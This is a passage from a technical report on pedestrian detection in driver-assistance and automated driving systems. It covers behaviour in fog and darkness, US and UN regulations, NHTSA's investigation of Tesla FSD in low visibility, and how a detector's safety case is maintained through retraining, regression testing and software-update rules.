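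Developers can estimate *p* from test data inside the domain, but usually not outside it. Suppose a fleet's detectors return 1,000 doubtful detections in fog. The cars should brake if 100 of them are people on a collision course (*p* = 10%), but not if only 10 are (*p* = 1%). Developers cannot tell from the confidence scores which is true, because training did not make the scores meaningful for fog.

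Fog also increases both kinds of harm. *M* rises because the driver is less likely to see the pedestrian in time, which weakens the SMIRK team's reason for cancelling doubtful detections. *G* rises because the driver behind has less time to react. The two may not rise by the same factor, so a threshold that is right on a clear day may be too high or too low in fog.

### Switching off, warning, slowing and radar

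Switching the system off outside its domain prevents ghost braking there but also removes all the protection. The four cars in AAA's latest tests avoided 12 of 20 collisions at night with a pedestrian target in ordinary clothing, and a rule that disabled the systems in darkness would have allowed all 12 of those collisions. Switching off makes more sense when the sensor is useless, for instance when mud covers the lens, as long as the driver knows the system is off.

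A warning about the conditions has few drawbacks and leaves the braking system on, but it has to come well before the danger. At 70 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 53 metres to stop. A warning that appears when a pedestrian is 25 metres away is far too late, but a message about fog could come minutes earlier. One drawback is that drivers who see the same message on every misty morning may stop paying attention to it.

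Slowing down early does more, because it keeps the stopping distance within the range at which the detector works. If the system responds after *t* seconds and brakes at a rate *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. Suppose fog reduces the detector's reliable range to 25 metres, *t* is half a second and *a* is 8 metres per second squared. The car needs about 33 metres from 70 km/h but only 19 from 50. An automated driving system can reduce its speed in this way. An emergency brake does not control the car's ordinary speed, so the driver has to do it.

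The emergency brake can still respond in stages. From 70 km/h, it could brake at 3 metres per second squared for one second while the camera delivers ten more images. If those images confirm a person, the car brakes fully and stops after about 35 metres in total, compared with 43 if it had spent that second without braking. If they do not, it releases the brakes, having lost about 11 km/h. This makes ghost braking milder, but it helps only if the extra images contain new information, and a detector impaired by fog may make the same error on all ten.

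Radar is much less sensitive to fog and darkness than a camera, so it is a natural second source. Sämann and Gross suggest switching to a separate branch of the system that uses other sensors or training data. They also suggest an emergency mode that ends the automated function as soon as possible, which for an emergency brake amounts to switching off.

Radar measures distance and speed well but often cannot distinguish a person from another object of similar size. In SMIRK, the radar only triggers the camera check. If the radar could have triggered braking by itself, the car would probably have braked for the cones and cubes that it correctly ignored in its 13 tests with objects. Radar is therefore better used to support a doubtful camera detection, or to justify gentle braking, than to trigger a full stop by itself.

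### What regulators require in any domain

A manufacturer cannot choose an ODD that falls short of the legal minimum, which in the United States will include darkness. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the systems must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, and most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. Fleet Equipment's *NHTSA finalizes AEB rule for light-duty trucks; heavy-duty rule being finalized* says the brakes must respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). Once the rule applies, a manufacturer will not be able to satisfy it by warning in the owner's manual that the system may not work in the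 dark.

Cars sold in late 2026 do not yet have to meet the standard. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA clarified the rules on warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but denied the industry's other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body for carmakers, has asked a federal appeals court to review the standard.

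UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, in cars and vans in the countries that apply it. The original version required pedestrian braking only in daylight, so it was less demanding than FMVSS 127 on this point. The Council of the EU listed changes to the regulation among the proposals that the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, might adopt in June 2026. Developers therefore need to check which version applies to their car before relying on the daylight limit.

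Regulation 157 requires some protection for pedestrians even though the roads it covers are closed to them. At up to 60 km/h, the car has to avoid an adult or child who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h and would otherwise be hit near the middle of the car. At higher speeds, it has to try to reduce the risk of a collision. The regulation allows the system to perform worse in other conditions, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its behaviour there.

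WP.29 adopted a broader regulation on 24 June 2026. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes it as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, with a safety case at its centre. It covers vehicles including cars, vans, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) gives its number as 185 and records late changes to its requirements on fallback, the system's response when it can no longer drive normally. Manufacturers will have to show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human.

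As of October 2026, Regulation 185 is probably adopted but not yet binding. In a notice, the United Nations (2026), which keeps the treaty records, still calls the text a draft and describes a procedure that lets countries object or decline to apply it. Regulation 157 took almost seven months from adoption to entry into force, and at the same pace Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027. The UN News (2026) estimate that it would enter into force within about a month therefore looks too early.

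### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that uses only cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced software that should recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. The alleged defect is that the software fails to detect deteriorating visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. By March 2026, investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian.

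In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

These findings are good evidence that the software can fail in ordinary bad visibility, but they do not give a failure rate. Nine crashes among millions of cars could result from a rare fault, or from a common one that drivers usually correct. The investigators have asked Tesla for the distance driven in each mode. That would help, but they would also need to know how much of that distance was in fog or glare.

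NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, requires Tesla to state how long its system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before the system disengages. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise. Regulation 157 sets a minimum time for the driver to take over from a Level 3 system, but for this Level 2 system the investigators first have to find out how much time the driver gets.

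In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. Tesla must also explain public claims, including its statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which would give a driver who believed it little reason to take over in snow.

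Two further requests from NHTSA show the same trade-off as SMIRK's emergency brake. The agency has asked what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Jalopnik blames those limits on the lack of radar. That is plausible for fog and dust, but the published findings do not show how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented.

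The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which focuses on whether the system detects the deterioration and alerts the driver early enough (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, and that such an analysis usually takes up to 18 months and ends in closure or a push for a recall. That would mean a decision by about September 2027. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about false braking (NHTSA, 2026). No recall had followed by early October.

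### Who is responsible at the boundary

The best argument for a narrow ODD is that no developer can test every road in every kind of weather. A manufacturer that states where its evidence ends makes a claim that others can check, and it can widen the domain as evidence accumulates. The speed limit in Regulation 157 rose in this way, from 60 km/h in the original version to 130 km/h now. Mercedes' Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, also has a narrow domain. As of April 2026, US drivers could use it only on certain roads in California and Nevada, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

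Critics can object that stating a limit does not enforce it. Suppose a system misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and a fifth of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night. Its overall miss rate is about 2.1%. If the manufacturer excludes darkness from the ODD but leaves the system on at night, the miss rate in the safety case falls to 0.1% and responsibility for the misses at night shifts, but the car still misses the same people.

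Leaving the boundary to drivers is hardest to justify where they cannot perceive it. Drivers can see that it is dark, but not that a detector fails on reflective strips or that glare has washed out a camera image while the road looks clear to them. Long stretches of smooth assistance can also make them less attentive. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, includes a warning that people can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones, although the driver remains responsible. Pedestrians bear most of the harm without knowing the system's limits or having agreed to them.

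Manufacturers can reasonably reply that drivers were responsible for seeing pedestrians long before cars had detectors, and that a system that helps on some nights is better than none. They can also argue that if they were held responsible for every failure outside the ODD, they might switch the system off there, and more people would die.

This reply is convincing for emergency braking, which leaves the driver's task unchanged. It is much weaker for supervised assistance, because a system that steers for an hour without trouble changes how the driver behaves, and the manufacturer profits from that convenience. It hardly applies to Level 3, where the manufacturer invites the driver to stop watching. It seems fairest to hold drivers responsible for limits they can perceive and have been clearly told about, such as darkness or speed, and manufacturers responsible for limits that only the car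 can detect. Under that rule, Tesla would be responsible for detecting glare that blinds the camera but not the driver, and a driver who ignored a timely and unmistakable alert would be responsible for what followed.

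## Changing the model or the domain after release

A manufacturer that learns of a weakness after release, such as poor detection in glare, can change the detector or restrict the conditions in which the car relies on it. Either remedy affects the safety case, which covers one fixed model in one ODD.

### Why a fixed model needs maintenance

A detector's parameters stay fixed after release, but the conditions it operates in change. People buy new styles of coat, delivery firms start using cargo bikes, towns rebuild junctions, and a supplier may replace the camera's sensor with one that renders colours differently. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to maintain the safety case throughout the system's life, and to decide before release how they will respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

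The decline can be gradual. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people in a new style of coat and 0.5% of everyone else. As the share of people wearing the coat grows from one in a thousand to one in fifty, the overall miss rate rises from 0.52% to 0.89%, although the car has never left its ODD.

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose that developers search the safety case for conditions that would invalidate it if they changed, and monitor those conditions. In one of their examples, a classifier is right 87% of the time and meets a certain kind of object once every ten hours, so it makes an error about once every 77 hours. If the system starts to meet the object every two hours, it makes an error about every 15 hours at the same accuracy. Counting detections can reveal this change without labels. Picardi and colleagues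 also suggest watching for events that tend to precede accidents, such as frequent emergency stops.

### Retraining offline

The controlled alternative to online training is to send examples of the problem to the developers, who use them to build the next release:

1. The cars record possible failures, for instance when the driver brakes hard and the detector has returned no box. They also save some images at random, because a trigger of this kind misses any person whom the driver did not notice either.
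2. People label the recordings by the same rules as the original data. If no rule fits a case, such as a new kind of scooter, someone has to write one first.
3. The developers retrain the model on old and new images together, so that it does not lose what it learned from the old ones.
4. They test the new version on people and places that it did not meet in training. A recording they have used for training can no longer serve as independent evidence.
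5. Someone with the power to refuse the release compares the new version with the old one and decides.
6. The manufacturer sends the update to a small share of the cars, and later to the rest.
7. The developers check whether the problem has gone and whether any new one has appeared.

A staged release is good at exposing common faults but not rare ones. If 1,000 cars receive the update first and each encounters ten pedestrians a day, a fault that affects one encounter in a million will take about 100 days to appear, on average. Developers therefore have to find most of the rarer faults in testing before release.

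### New misses behind a better average

In software engineering, a "regression" is a failure in a case that the previous version handled. Suppose developers run two versions of a detector on the same 10,000 encounters, each with a different person. The old version misses 100 people. The new one finds 50 of them but misses 20 whom the old one found.

| | New version finds the person | New version misses the person |
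|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the person | 9,880 | 20 |
| Old version misses the person | 50 | 50 |

The miss rate falls from 1% to 0.7%. This drop is unlikely to be chance, since two equally good versions would produce a split as uneven as 50 to 20 only about once in 2,000 comparisons.

But suppose 400 of the 10,000 people are children, and the old version missed four of them. If 16 of the 20 new misses are children and none of the 50 newly found people are, the miss rate rises from 1% to 5% for children and falls from 1% to about 0.5% for everyone else. On a road where more than about 11% of pedestrians are children, the new version would miss more people than the old one.

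An update can improve a detector's average performance and still make it worse at detecting some pedestrians, because the detector uses the same parameters for everyone. A change that raises detection scores for road workers in reflective jackets may lower them for small figures in plain clothes. The average also leaves out the effect on drivers. Someone who has driven past the same school for a year may have come to rely on the car's braking there, and would have no reason to suspect last night's update had made it less reliable.

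### Testing the new version against the old

Before release, a regression test should show that every slice of the data that matters for safety still meets its own limit on misses. For SMIRK, those slices would include children, road workers and people at the edge of the image. The test should also show that the new version misses no more than a small, stated share of the people the old one found. The developers need to choose the slices and limits before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick ones that the new version happens to pass.

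Small slices cannot provide this evidence. If the new version finds all 400 children that the old one found, the rule of three still puts the upper bound on the loss at 0.75%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 such children with no misses. Comparing many slices also makes false alarms more likely. If developers compare 20 independent slices and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the new version is no worse anywhere. They can repeat the comparison on fresh images for any slice that raises an alarm, but they should not keep repeating it until the new version passes.

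Limiting how much detection can worsen in each slice, and having a person review every new miss at close range, makes more sense than banning all new misses. A ban would block almost every update, because even two models trained on the same images from different random starting values will classify some borderline cases differently. In the example, the developers should probably add images of children and retrain before releasing anything. Until then, the old version would stay in use, and it misses 30 more people than the new one in every 10,000 encounters like those in the test.

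The comparison also has to cover the whole system at the settings the cars will use. A retrained model may give the same people lower scores, in which case SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 would no longer suit it. Developers need to make the same slice-by-slice comparison for ghost braking, because they can always reduce misses by accepting more false detections.

NHTSA asked Tesla whether reducing false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards. Answering that question calls for this kind of comparison.

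### Transfer assurance

Picardi and colleagues write that developers who retrain a model after release currently have to repeat the full assessment and write a new safety case. Nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the model. Picardi and colleagues want the work to be proportionate to the change. They take the idea from transfer learning, in which developers freeze most layers of a network and retrain the others. In their approach, called transfer assurance, developers keep parts of the safety case fixed and reassess the rest.

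The process has three stages. In initial development, the developers complete AMLAS and design monitors for the assumptions in the safety case. Change analysis begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants an improvement. People judge which claims the change affects and record their reasons; Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to do this. The analysis may lead to a new model, or only to a new operating restriction and a safety case with a narrower scope. In redevelopment, the developers retrain the model if necessary, repeat the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

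Picardi and colleagues do not say which AMLAS results survive which change, but their reasoning suggests roughly this division:

| Part of the safety case | New model, same ODD | Same model, wider ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | Stand, unless field cases reveal a gap | Redo for the new conditions |
| Existing images and labels | Stand | Stand, but cover only the old conditions |
| Record of how the developers trained the model | Redo | Stands |
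| Verification results | Redo in full | Stand for the old conditions; test the new ones |
| Run-time monitors | Check again with the new model | Extend to the new limits |
| Tests of the complete system | Repeat | Stand for the old conditions; test the new ones |

Freezing some of a model's layers before retraining saves some assurance work, but developers still have to rerun the tests. Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need new assurance work on the frozen part of a model. That is reasonable for the record of how they built that part, but not for the test results. If the developers froze the first 150 of the 191 layers in SMIRK's detector and retrained the other 41, every bounding box would still depend on the retrained layers. Rerunning a stored test takes little work. Most of the saving comes from not having to collect images, check labels and analyse hazards again.

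Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that the method still lacks a strategy for partially assuring a model that learns in increments. It also lacks guidance on when to gather new data, label finer categories or restrict the scope.

### Adding night driving to SMIRK

Extending SMIRK's ODD to clear nights shows how much of a safety case one new condition can affect. The night-time figures below are assumptions, not test results.

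The developers start with the requirements, because their hazard ratings may no longer hold. In the dark, the driver may not see a pedestrian the detector misses, so the developers could no longer rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable. That would weaken the case for letting two checks cancel a detection.

The ODD would also need a lower speed limit at night, perhaps 60 km/h. Suppose the camera can pick out a person in dark clothes at 30 metres with low beams. With the response time and braking assumed in the fog example, a car needs 33 metres to stop from 70 km/h, but only 26 from 60. Even at 60, the car would have only about a quarter of a second to find the person before it was too late to stop, enough for two or three images instead of about forty. SMIRK could not meet its requirement for misses within 50 metres, so the developers would have to replace that requirement with a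 strict limit on misses in the first few images after a person comes into the light.

The daytime images and their labels would still be valid. For the night data, the developers could repeat the grid of 4,928 scenarios for each combination of low or high beams and dark, pale or reflective clothing, which makes 29,568 new scenarios and about 1.1 terabytes of images. They would also need evidence that the simulator reproduces headlights, reflective material and camera noise realistically. The labelling rule would have to change too, because the simulator supplies a box even for a person who is invisible in the dark, and training on such labels would teach the detector to report people where the image shows only black pixels.

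The developers could then train one model for day and night, which would mean repeating all the daytime tests, or add a separate night model. Adding a separate model would leave the daytime detector unchanged, so its verification results would still apply. Picardi and colleagues recommend choosing a retraining strategy partly to reduce the assurance work. However, using two models requires a switch between them, which needs its own tests at dusk and with a faulty light sensor.

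SMIRK's anomaly detector would also need retraining. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value in a dark cut-out is below 0.06, even an all-black reconstruction has an error below 0.0036, under the rejection limit of 0.004. The detector might then accept any object that is dark enough. The car would also need an ODD monitor to enforce the lower speed limit, or at least to warn the driver.

In the system tests, the team would repeat the pedestrian scenarios at night and replace some of the cones and cubes with reflective posts and signs. At least one test should switch models while the car approaches a person. If the daytime anomaly detector had just wrongly rejected that person, SMIRK's rule against reconsidering a rejected object could keep the person rejected after the switch to the night model.

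### Retraining the model or narrowing the domain

Narrowing the ODD is usually faster than retraining the detector, if the car or its operator can enforce the new limit. The operator of a driverless fleet could stop night service the same evening, whereas collecting and labelling new images and testing the retrained detector is likely to take weeks or months. But adding a warning to the manual does not change how a car already on the road behaves.

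Retraining means more labelling and testing for the manufacturer, while restricting the domain takes away part of a function that owners paid for. The law also limits how far a manufacturer can narrow the domain. FMVSS 127, for example, will limit how far it can exclude darkness.

Cars already sold complicate retraining because they may not all have the same hardware. If a fleet contains three generations of camera, developers need to run regression tests on all three, and the oldest computers may be too slow for the new model. Cars with those computers may have to keep the old model with a narrower ODD.

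Narrowing the ODD can invalidate an average miss rate, even when every remaining condition was already part of the ODD. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people on country roads, which account for 90% of encounters, and 5% in towns, which account for the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.59%. If the manufacturer withdrew the system from country roads for an unrelated reason, the miss rate in the remaining domain would be 5%. The safety case would then need separate results for towns, although the detector had not changed.

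When a detector has a serious weakness, it is often best to narrow the domain at once, retrain the detector, and widen the domain again when the new version has passed its tests. This works well for a driverless fleet. For emergency braking, narrowing the domain makes sense only if the weakness does more harm than the system prevents in the excluded conditions, as it might if cars were braking hard for shadows on a motorway.

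### Rules on software updates

In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets rules for changing the software afterwards. It came into force in January 2021, and the European Union has added it to its own approval system. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, the regulation has applied in the EU since 7 July 2026 to new complete cars in normal production if their manufacturer's updates affect approved characteristics after registration.

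Each manufacturer needs a certificate for the system it uses to manage updates, which is valid for at most three years. The UN (2021) defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", including changes to configuration parameters. A retrained detector and a new confidence threshold both fit this definition. A car that trains itself receives no package, so the definition does not seem to cover online training.

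Before each update, the manufacturer has to assess whether it affects any approved system. If the update changes a function, the manufacturer must also consider whether:

- the information it gave the authority needs changing;
- the old test results no longer cover the vehicle;
- the change affects the type approval.

Retraining a pedestrian detector could invalidate earlier test results, because the new model may return different bounding boxes for the same dummy on the same track. The manufacturer would therefore need evidence that the emergency braking test results are still valid. If a change affects technical performance or documents covered by Regulation 156 itself, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can accept the change or require a further test report.

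Manufacturers must also keep a record of the software versions behind each approval, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files. This resembles the fingerprint check for a fixed model. If an update leads to an extended or new approval, the identification number of the approved software must change.

If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement covers faulty installations, but not a detector that installs correctly and misses more children than the previous version did. A manufacturer that wants to be able to withdraw such a detector has to plan for that separately.

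According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the closest international standard is ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023). The UN's guidance on applying Regulation 156 refers to it, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) notes that this guidance is not mandatory.

The rules on software updates are still changing. WP.29 adopted a revised version of Regulation 156 in November 2025 by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to amend the regulations for emergency braking and automated lane keeping by adding provisions on software updates. Manufacturers could then seek separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones, for instance when the new cars have different hardware. This would suit a fleet with several generations of camera.

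Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to confirm that every update has passed verification and validation, but it sets no limit on regressions. A manufacturer could correctly document the update with 20 new misses, pass the official braking tests again and release it, even though the miss rate for children had risen fivefold.
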